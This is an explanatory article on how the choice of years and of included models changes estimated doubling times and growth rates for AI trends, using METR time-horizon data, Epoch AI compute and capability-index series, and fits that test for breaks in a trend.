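# How the choice of years and models changes claims about AI trends

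## How the choice of years changes a doubling time

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant rate. Researchers and journalists often use doubling times to describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI), such as growth in the computing power used to train models or in the length of the tasks that models can complete. To estimate one, an analyst collects dated measurements of individual models, fits a line through them and calculates the doubling time from the slope. The analyst has to decide which years to include, which models to count and whether the rate stayed the same throughout, and each decision can change the estimate.

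The choice of years alone can greatly change a doubling time. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, tracks the length of tasks that leading models can complete about half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. In January 2026, it published doubling times for this length from several starting years, all based on the same pool of tasks (METR, 2026). The doubling time was 196 days for models released from 2019 on, 165 days for models from 2023 on, and 109 days for models from 2024 on. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, while 109 days means growth of about ten times.

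### Fitting a line to a logarithm

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals curves upward ever more steeply when plotted against time, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. Analysts therefore take the logarithm first and fit the line to that. Base 2 is convenient, because a rise of one unit then equals one doubling. Let y be the quantity in doublings and t the release date in years, with t̄ and ȳ their averages. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope, in doublings per year, is

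slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

and the doubling time follows from it:

doubling time in months = 12 / slope

An unusually high final model shortens the estimated doubling time more when the fitting window, the span between the earliest and latest dates in the fit, is shorter. Suppose that nine models appear at half-yearly intervals, from t = 0 to t = 4 years, and that the quantity doubles every 6 months, so the slope is 2 doublings a year. Now suppose that the last model is one doubling too high, at 9 doublings instead of 8. This raises the fitted slope by the last model's distance from the mean date divided by Σ(t − t̄)², the sum of all the models' squared distances from that date. With all nine points, the slope rises by 2/15 of a doubling a year, and the doubling time falls to 5.6 months. With only the last five points, the slope rises by 1/2.5, or 0.4, and the doubling time falls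 to 5.0 months. With only the last three, the slope rises by 0.5/0.5, or 1, and the doubling time falls to 4.0 months.

If the same surprise occurs at t = 2 instead, in the middle of the full window, it raises the whole line slightly but leaves the slope at exactly 2, because its distance from the mean date is zero. In the five-point window, t = 2 is the first point, so the same high value lowers the slope to 1.6, and the doubling time is 7.5 months.

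Statisticians call this pull leverage. A point's leverage is how far the fitted line moves at that point's date when the point's value changes by one unit. For a straight-line fit, it equals 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(t − t̄)², where n is the number of points, t is the point's date and t̄ is the mean date. Leverage grows with the square of the distance from the mean date, so the first or last point always has the most. Endpoint bias is the error that comes from where a window starts or stops, including the effect of any unusual model at its edge.

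Random noise also makes the slope more uncertain in a short window. If each point scatters around the true line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is σ/√Σ(t − t̄)². For evenly spaced points, that sum grows roughly as the cube of the window's length, because a longer window has more points and they lie further from its middle. The standard error therefore varies roughly as length to the power −3/2, and halving a long window makes the slope about 2.8 times as uncertain. The table applies this to the nine-point series. Its last column assumes that about 95% of points fall within a factor of two of the true line.

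| Points in the fit | Leverage of the last point | Doubling time if the last point is one doubling high | 95% range from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine (4 years) | 0.38 | 5.6 months | 5.3 to 6.9 months |
| Last five (2 years) | 0.60 | 5.0 months | 4.6 to 8.7 months |
| Last three (1 year) | 0.83 | 4.0 months | 3.5 to 20 months |

A factor of two is a realistic amount of scatter. In a January note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) put the usual error bar on a single model at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. Much of that error is common to all models, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts them together, and a shared shift does not change the slope of the trend line. The last column is therefore somewhat too pessimistic for METR's data.

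### The case for each kind of window

Most of the evidence for using a long window is in that table. With four years of data, a single lucky model, late release or badly measured score has less effect on the doubling time, and researchers have less room to pick a flattering start date after seeing the result. A short series can also contain too little data to answer a question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked for an acceleration on the benchmark WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived and warned that it had little statistical power to detect a change.

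A long window can also mislead, because if the rate has changed, the fit averages the old pace with the new one. More data of the same kind will not fix this. Suppose the same nine models have no noise, and the quantity doubles every 6 months up to t = 2 and every 3 months afterwards. A fit to all nine points gives a doubling time of 4.0 months, which is wrong for both halves. A fit to the last five points gives 3.0 months, the correct current doubling time. Anyone who wants to know how fast AI is improving now, or will improve next year, therefore has good reason to prefer the recent data.

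Which error is worse depends on how much the pace changed. In the series just described, the nine-point slope falls short of the current pace by one doubling a year, while noise of the size assumed in the table would give the five-point slope a standard error of only about 0.3, so the five-point fit is much more accurate. If the pace had risen only from 2.0 to 2.2 doublings a year, the nine-point slope would fall short by just 0.1, and the nine-point fit would be much more accurate. The choice of window therefore depends on a belief about whether the rate changed, and that belief needs evidence other than the short fit it is used to justify.

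### What METR and Epoch AI measure

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They paid skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. They ran each AI model on the same tasks and fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. It does not measure how long a model can work by itself, and models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

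Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so doubling a score has no meaning, and analysts state ECI trends in points per year instead. The slope formula and everything about leverage apply to these trends unchanged.

### METR's doubling times, window by window

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues published the first fit covering a long period. They regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on release date for 13 models from 2019 to early 2025 and found a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Their earlier exploratory work covered nine models from 2023 and 2024 and used only two of the task collections: HCAST, whose tasks take from a minute to about 30 hours, and RE-Bench, a few eight-hour research problems. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet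 added, the doubling time for this subset was 191 days, a growth rate within 11% of the long-run one.

When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024, however, the doubling time fell to about three months, or 104 days on the full set of tasks. They judged that no extrapolation from such unstable results would be robust, so they lengthened the window. They wrote 66 tasks, each lasting a few seconds to half a minute, so that they could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the trend back to 2019. They kept the possible acceleration in the paper as a remark. It rested on six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a later commentary.

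The estimate from those six points held up fairly well. By January 2026 METR had results for models up to November 2025 on the original tasks, and the fit from 2024 on gave a doubling time of 109 days, close to the earlier 104. The long fit also changed little, from 212 days to 196. A revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* added newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and still reported a doubling time of about seven months. These stable long-run estimates are weak evidence about the pace in 2025, because a year of fast growth may barely change the slope of a fit that starts in 2019.

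In Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, METR also enlarged the pool of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Because METR reported both versions, readers can separate the effect of the choice of years from the effect of the tasks.

| Models released from | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 196 days (6.4 months), with the old values for models before 2023 |
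| 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 89 days (2.9 months) |

Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 makes growth about 50% faster on either set of tasks. Replacing the tasks while keeping the start year makes it about 25% faster. Part of that 25% comes from a change of models, because METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The start year therefore matters at least twice as much here as the new tasks do. It also matters far more than uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, which changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation tested in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026).

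The new tasks steepened the trend line because they lowered time horizons near the start of the window and raised them near the end, and points near either end have the most leverage on the slope. On the revised set, the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions from 2023 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from the second half of 2025, rose by 55% and 11%. A 7% rise for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is nearer the middle, had almost no effect on the slope.

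The perfect agreement in the table's first row is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two fits share some of their data. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the revised tasks and reused their old values in the new fit. Those points are the furthest from the mean date, so they do the most to determine the left end of the line.

METR's confidence intervals do not account for the choice of start date or models. METR computes them by redrawing the tasks and the models' attempts many times and refitting the line each time, while keeping the start date and the list of models fixed. The 131-day doubling time has an interval of 107 to 161 days. The 89-day doubling time, which comes from the same tasks but a start date one year later, falls outside that interval.

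*METR Time Horizons* describes the recent pace as one doubling about every 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year. It explains this as a blend of about 4 months for models from 2024 and 2025 and 3 months for models from 2025 alone. METR's own January fits on the revised tasks give 4.3 months for models from 2023 on and 2.9 for models from 2024 on. Neither is 3.5, and the commentary seems to have dated both windows a year too late. The latest figure is 3.6 months, from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It looks like a slowdown compared with January's 2.9 months and a speed-up compared with January's 4.3, but only a comparison with the same start year and the same tasks could show either.

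### Single years and the newest models

Some estimates use even shorter windows of a single calendar year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by Redwood Research in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. His 2024 figure is far from the 104 days that Kwa and colleagues found for models of the same year. A likely reason is that, with so few points, comparing the best models at the start and end of a year can give a very different result from fitting a line through the models released in between. The estimates also depend on how models near the year boundary are dated. Greenblatt used public release dates, which put o3 in 2025, but OpenAI announced it in December 2024, so using announcement dates would move it to 2024. Greenblatt also thought the 2025 data were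 consistent with a single jump at o3 followed by near-normal growth.

In a later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, down from about 4.4 in the August estimate. The new estimate also covered the last months of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, and METR had revised its tasks in the meantime.

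METR's newest measurements have the most leverage in any such fit and are also the least precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is almost two and a half doublings above the estimate, and in the invented series a single doubling was enough to shorten the doubling time from 6 months to 4. The estimate is this imprecise because METR has too few hard tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models when it was published, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's time horizon. METR now warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable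 with its current tasks.

The choice of years also determines which range of task lengths a trend covers, and doublings may be easier in some ranges than in others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 stood at about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, near the bottom of the easy range, so a trend fitted from that date includes some easier doublings. These cannot explain all of the recent speed, because progress was also fast above that range. On the revised tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November,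 a doubling every 3.7 months, although this figure depends entirely on two data points.

### What the difference does to a forecast

Kwa and colleagues count a month of human work as 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from a time horizon of 1 hour. Those doublings would take about 52 months at a doubling time of 7 months and about 27 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of roughly an hour in February 2025, so the horizon would reach a month in the middle of 2029 at the slower rate and in the spring of 2027 at the faster one.

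Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose which years to extrapolate from in a forecast. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent pace might be faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have implied about 60 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. By early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

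## How the choice of models changes a trend

The choice of models can change a trend as much as the choice of years. An inclusion rule decides which models count as data points, and different rules can give very different growth rates from the same database. For example, Epoch AI found in 2024 that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year across all notable models since 2010. The factor was 5.3 for models that ranked in the top ten for compute at release, 9.5 for notable language models since 2017, and 10.9 for OpenAI's five flagship GPT models.

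### What the common rules measure

Counting all notable models measures the field as a whole. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis counted a model as notable if it beat the state of the art on a recognised benchmark, its paper had more than 1,000 citations, it had historical importance, or many people used it. Because new papers have had little time to collect citations, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used their own judgement to select models from 2020 on in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Their data set later grew into Epoch AI's database, *Data on AI Models*, which now also counts a model as notable if it cost more than a million dollars to develop. This new criterion may steepen the trend, because few early models cost that much and a model that did used a lot of compute almost by definition.

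Counting only models that ranked in the top N by training compute when they were released measures the frontier, and the compute needed to qualify rises as models grow. Epoch AI now calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10²³ operations. A fixed threshold like this removes most models from early years but few from recent ones, which raises the early average and makes growth look slower.

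When a trend includes only one kind of model, its growth rate can partly reflect those models catching up with the largest AI systems. Language models started far below the largest systems of 2017 and reached the frontier around 2020. Growth among the ten largest language models after mid-2020 was 5.0 times a year, about half the rate for notable language models since 2017.

Using only one developer's models removes differences between companies but leaves few data points. For the five flagship GPT models, the 90% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 4.0 to 62.6 times a year. When Epoch AI used every OpenAI model that had ranked in the company's own top ten, the rate fell to 5.3 times a year. The same rule gave rates of 4.9 for Google DeepMind and 7.1 for Meta.

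A trend based only on public models measures what outsiders can use, so it also depends on how long developers hold models back. If the abilities of developers' internal models double every 6 months, but the delay before release grows from 3 months to 9 over two years, the public models will show only 18 months of progress in those 24 months. Their abilities will appear to double every 8 months.

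### Record-setting models and frequent releases

Record-setting models are those that scored higher than every earlier release on a given measure. It is reasonable to use only these models to measure how far the best models have come, because a small, cheap model released today has no bearing on that. But leaving out the weaker releases can hide a stall. If the best score stops rising, no new point enters the fit, and the line keeps its old slope. A rule that includes the top ten models would still admit those just below the record, and the line would begin to flatten.

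A single outlier can also keep later models from setting records for years. Sevilla and colleagues found only seven models that set a compute record between 2016 and 2022. When they removed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017 with exceptionally high compute, the number rose to nine because several later models now counted as records. The doubling time fell from 8.5 months to 7.5, and the trend line fit the points much better. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record compute budgets because outliers are likely to dominate them.

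Some benchmark records are partly luck, because measured scores include random error. If the number of releases per year stays constant, luck adds about the same amount to the best score each year, so the trend's slope hardly changes. If releases become more frequent, the best score rises faster than the typical one. Suppose the typical model's ability doubles every 6 months, individual scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and an analyst keeps only the best score of each year. On average, the best of two models scores 0.56 standard deviations above the typical model, and the best of ten scores 1.54 above it. If the number of releases grows from two a year to ten a year over two years, the best score gains an extra 0.49 doublings, and the doubling time appears to be 5.3 months instead of 6.

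Frequent releases also keep the best available model more up to date. The newest model is on average six months old if a developer releases one a year, and one month old if it releases one every two months. Comparing the best available models at fixed dates, such as the end of each year, therefore shows a one-off gain worth five months of progress when a developer switches from yearly to two-monthly releases. A fit that places each model at its own release date avoids this error.

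### Training compute from 2012 to 2022

The first widely cited trend in training compute came from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute". It covered 15 systems from 2012 onwards and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. OpenAI chose relatively well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate it. It aimed for estimates correct within a factor of two to three.

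This rule selects models by the same quantity that the trend measures. In an appendix, OpenAI listed important results that had used little compute and left them out of the fit. One was the Transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models are based on. Its training took about as much compute as that of VGG, an image classifier from 2014, while Google's 2016 translation system took almost 900 times as much. The fitted rate therefore describes the projects that used the most compute in those years. It also agrees with a calculation from only two models. Compute rose about 300,000-fold, or 18.2 doublings, in the 61 months between AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, which is one doubling every 3.4 months.

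*"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) reports that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the three years before.

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 models from 1952 to 2022. Among the 98 from 2010 onwards, training compute doubled every 5.6 months. To find out why OpenAI's doubling time was shorter, at 3.4 months, they fitted their own data from September 2012 to December 2017, roughly OpenAI's window. With 31 models and a broader rule for including them, the doubling time was 3.7 months. Extending the window to February 2022 lengthened it to 5.7 months. If growth is measured in doublings per year, the selection of models accounts for about a fifth of the gap between 3.4 and 5.7 months, and the later data accounts for the rest.

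Sevilla and colleagues preferred another explanation, that a separate group of models using far more compute had split off from the main trend, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015. They first picked these models by eye, then set a threshold that selected the same ones, at 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models from around the same time. Training compute doubled every 9.9 months for the 16 large-scale models (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 17.1 months), compared with every 5.7 months for the other 72 models since 2010. Lower thresholds increased the number of large-scale models to as many as 32, but lengthened their doubling time only to 11.6 months.

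Separating large-scale models from regular ones explains less of OpenAI's result than the later data do. Removing the large-scale models from the 2012–2017 window lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 months to 4.5, which closes only half of the remaining gap. Sevilla and colleagues also said they were not confident in this distinction.

### The slowdown at the frontier

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) used Epoch AI's data but kept only models with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute. A line that bends from steep to flatter fitted these models far better than a straight line. Epoch AI places Lohn's slowdown at around 2017. Lohn also pointed to the gaps between GPT releases, which grew from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Those gaps are weak evidence of slower growth in compute, because each new model could be much larger than the last. Epoch AI's figure of 10.9 times a year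 comes from the same series, although a slowing trend fits that series better too.

With its top-ten rule, Epoch AI also found strong evidence of a slowdown. Growth since about 2018 was 4.2 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. The break could lie anywhere between October 2016 and August 2019. The size of the top group made little difference to growth over the whole period since 2010, which was between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year for every group size from 5 to 20. In a later analysis, Epoch AI again found growth of 4.2 times a year since 2018, with similar results for the top 5, 10 and 15 models and for start years from 2017 to 2019.

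Including or excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero changed the growth rate more than the choice of N did. Epoch AI left them out because it considered them atypical, since most of their compute went into simulating games. Including both lowers the estimated growth after the break from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. They appeared in 2017, just before the break, so they raise the trend line where its two parts meet, which makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

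| Study | Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4 times | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | late 2015–2022 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | 333 notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
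| Epoch AI | Top ten at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3 times | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Top ten at release, without the two AlphaGo systems | about 2018–May 2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |

The growth rate for the most expensive models was 2.3 times a year in the 2022 study and 4.2 in the 2024 study, partly because the rule for choosing models changed and partly because the data were newer. To measure the effect of the rule, Epoch AI applied both versions to the 2024 data for the whole period since 2010. The old threshold of 0.76 standard deviations gave 3.7 times a year, and the top-ten rule gave 5.3. The rule alone can therefore make a large difference, but this comparison does not separate its effect from that of the newer data for the years after the break.

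A forecast made in June 2020 would have depended heavily on which models the forecaster counted. In the data available by then, training compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 a year for top-ten models. GPT-3's training took about 3×10²³ operations. Growth from there at the slower rate would put the largest model of December 2023 at about 2×10²⁵ operations, while the faster rate would put it at about 3×10²⁶. Epoch AI estimated that Gemini Ultra, which Google announced that month, took 5×10²⁵.

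Epoch AI's latest estimate, from September 2025, is that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. That matches the rate from 2022, so the trend under this broad rule for choosing models has stayed stable as the database has grown. By November 2026 the database held more than 3,700 models, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The same page gives newer rates for other quantities, such as a doubling every nine months in the computing capacity of AI chips sold worldwide. That rate can't be used as the growth rate of training compute, because developers can use a growing or shrinking share of their chips for a single training run.

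### Outside estimates of the newest models

Many developers no longer publish their training compute, so the newest data points are often estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it should be accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. Some estimates are based on leaks or on a model's benchmark scores.

Errors in such estimates may not cancel out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, had guessed about 3×10²⁶ for the Claude Opus 4 series. In response to Anthropic's statement, Nesov halved the hardware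 estimate from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000 in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

Overestimates confined to recent models steepen the trend, because points near either end of the period affect the slope most. Suppose that compute really grows 4.2 times a year, the models are evenly spread over time, and every estimate from the last year is three times too high. A fit to eight years of data then gives growth of 4.6 times a year, and a fit to three years gives 6.8. The real effect should be smaller, since only some of the points are Claude models. Correcting the estimates could also push some Claude models out of the top ten and so change which models are in the fit.

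An analyst can leave out the weakest estimates. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) kept only estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" and found a doubling time of 5.3 months for 47 frontier models. But the series ends in August 2024, so it cannot show whether growth has changed since then.

### Two cases from time horizons

O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a trend to METR's time horizons, using the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. They used only the 10 of 32 models whose names contain "gpt". This rule includes gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, but excludes OpenAI's o3. The chart of the result shows all 32 models, although the line is fitted to only 10.

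The selection barely changed the long-run rate. The ten models gave a doubling time of about 7 months, and all 32 gave 6.8. Both sets start with GPT-2 in 2019 and end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, so they share the points that can most affect the fitted trend. The ten are much less suitable for studying recent changes, because none of them came out between GPT-4o in May 2024 and gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

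Even the full set of 32 models is a selection. METR warns readers not to treat its published time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity, gives priority to evaluations that help it assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. It publishes a result only once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. In its May 2026 list, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were among the recent models without a time horizon. These gaps are at the end of the window, and they may be more likely for the strongest models because METR's current tasks cannot measure those models' time horizons reliably.

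## When a break in a trend is real and when the fit creates it

Fitting a straight trend line means assuming that the pace of progress never changed. If it did change, the trend has a break, which can be a one-off jump in level or a lasting change in slope. After a jump, progress continues at the old pace from a higher level, so the gap between the new trend and the old one stays the same size, whereas after a change in slope the gap keeps growing. A forecast based on the wrong kind of break therefore becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

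### Jumps and changes in slope

Analysts usually look for breaks with a hinge model, which joins two straight lines at a date τ:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero before τ and grows steadily after it, so the slope is b before the break and b + c afterwards. A hinge cannot represent a jump because the two lines must meet at τ. A jump model adds a fixed amount d to every value from τ onwards and keeps the slope at b.

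A fit that doesn't allow for a one-off jump can make the jump look like faster growth. Suppose a quantity doubles every 6 months, models appear every half-year from t = 0 to t = 4 years, and a one-off gain adds one doubling from t = 3 onwards. A single line through the five points from t = 2 to t = 4 gives a doubling time of 4.6 months, even though the rate never changed. A hinge fitted to all nine points has its best break at t = 2, a year before the jump, and the doubling time again appears to fall from 6 months to 4.6. The hinge accounts for 99.6% of the variation, so the fit looks excellent, but it is 1.4 doublings too high when extended to t = 6, an error of a factor of 2.6.

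The opposite mistake is easy to make soon after a break. If only one model has appeared since, a jump and a steeper slope can both fit it exactly. Later models show which one happened if they cover enough time, because their trend runs parallel to the old line after a jump but keeps moving away from it after a change in slope.

### Searching for the date of a break

Analysts rarely know the break date τ in advance, so they try many dates and keep the one with the smallest squared errors. A standard significance test assumes that they chose the date without looking at the data. Using that test on the best of many dates overstates the evidence for a break, because random scatter nearly always makes two lines fit better than one at some date. Ten independent tests on a series with no break, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring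 dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. For a fair test, analysts repeat the whole search on many simulated series with the same scatter but no break, and count how often the fit improves at least as much as it did on the real data.

Climate science had a long dispute of this kind. A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, made 1998 exceptionally hot. Trend lines that started there rose slowly, and many people believed global warming had paused. In 2017, Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Niamh Cahill showed in *Global temperature evolution: recent trends and some pitfalls* that the data fitted steady warming since the 1970s plus ordinary short-term variation. They found no significant slowdown, and no significant acceleration in the record-hot years from 2014 to 2016 either. Earlier claims of a slowdown had often relied on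 tests that didn't account for people having picked the start date by looking for a period of slow warming.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI fitted a hinge, two straight lines that meet at a break date, to the record-setting scores on its capabilities index, the ECI. It extended the index back to December 2021 by including older models with as few as three benchmark results. Of 149 models up to December 2025, 17 set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates, and 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. Scores grew by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

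A single line fitted to the same 17 scores would have hidden this change. It rises 10.9 points a year, about 30% slower than the hinge after the break. It would still have looked like a reasonable fit, because it accounts for 94% of the variation in the scores, compared with 96.5% for the hinge.

Epoch AI tested whether the extra line was worthwhile using two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for each additional parameter. The hinge scored lower, which is better, on both, by 5.2 points on AIC and 3.4 on BIC. This counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, which is lenient for a date chosen from 5,000. Counting it as two would cut the BIC advantage to 0.6. Epoch AI also resampled the 17 points at random 2,000 times, and the hinge had the better AIC in 90% of the resampled sets and the better BIC in about 80%. That is good evidence that the break does not depend on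 one or two models, but weaker evidence against chance, because the resampled sets contain any accidental bend in the original scores.

Epoch AI compared the hinge only with a straight line, but a jump fits the same scores almost as well as the hinge does. The best-fitting jump adds 7.3 points in December 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, and keeps the pace at 8.8 points a year before and after. With data up to the end of 2025, the two explanations were hard to tell apart, but their forecasts soon diverged.

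| Model fitted to the 17 record scores | Growth per year | AIC | Forecast for 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 10.9 points | 48.8 | 156.9 |
| Hinge in April 2024 | 8.3 points, then 15.5 | 43.6 | 162.9 |
| Jump of 7.3 points in December 2024 | 8.8 points | 44.6 | 156.7 |

On 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 set a new record of 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The hinge forecast was nearly exact, and the other two were about 6 points too low. This is the best evidence that the slope really changed, because the result came from models that were not used in the fit. No later model beat that record in Epoch AI's data up to mid-August, so the pace may have slowed since.

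A jump probably happened as well. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted a separate trend line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Record-setting reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for record-setting non-reasoning models. The two lines did not have to meet, so the fit could show a jump. In mid-September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, their line was about 4.7 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' pace.

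The record score for non-reasoning models rose unevenly within the overall trend of 6 points a year. It rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. Either ordinary models also sped up, months before reasoning models existed, or GPT-4's score is too high and makes the following year look like a stall. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 4 points lower than the March version. A lower starting point would make the early trend steeper and the acceleration smaller. As Epoch AI acknowledged, developers also began to use more computing power for answering questions and more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, in the same few months. Comparing reasoning with non-reasoning models therefore cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

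Growth in METR's time horizons sped up at around the same time, but the date is uncertain. Epoch AI's hinge fit put the break in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. Refitting a hinge to METR's record-setting models thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of them, gives a median date of April 2024. The 5th to 95th percentile range runs from January 2023 to May 2024, which excludes October. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, between the two estimates, so these fits cannot show whether the acceleration began before or after that release.

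### The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published speed-ups for several possible break dates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Both fits used the same scores, but the later break left only two months for the new slope, ending with Mythos Preview. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, whose score was back on the old trend. A jump in scores could explain this pattern, because Mythos is a larger model family than Opus.

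More evidence was available by November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. On Anthropic's index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

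The ratio depends on the baseline as much as on the recent data. The new pace is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. If the baseline were a faster stretch of 18 points a year, the same recent progress would count as a speed-up of only 1.6. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, this matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The ratio's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two, and deciding which earlier stretch was the fastest sustained one still requires judgment.

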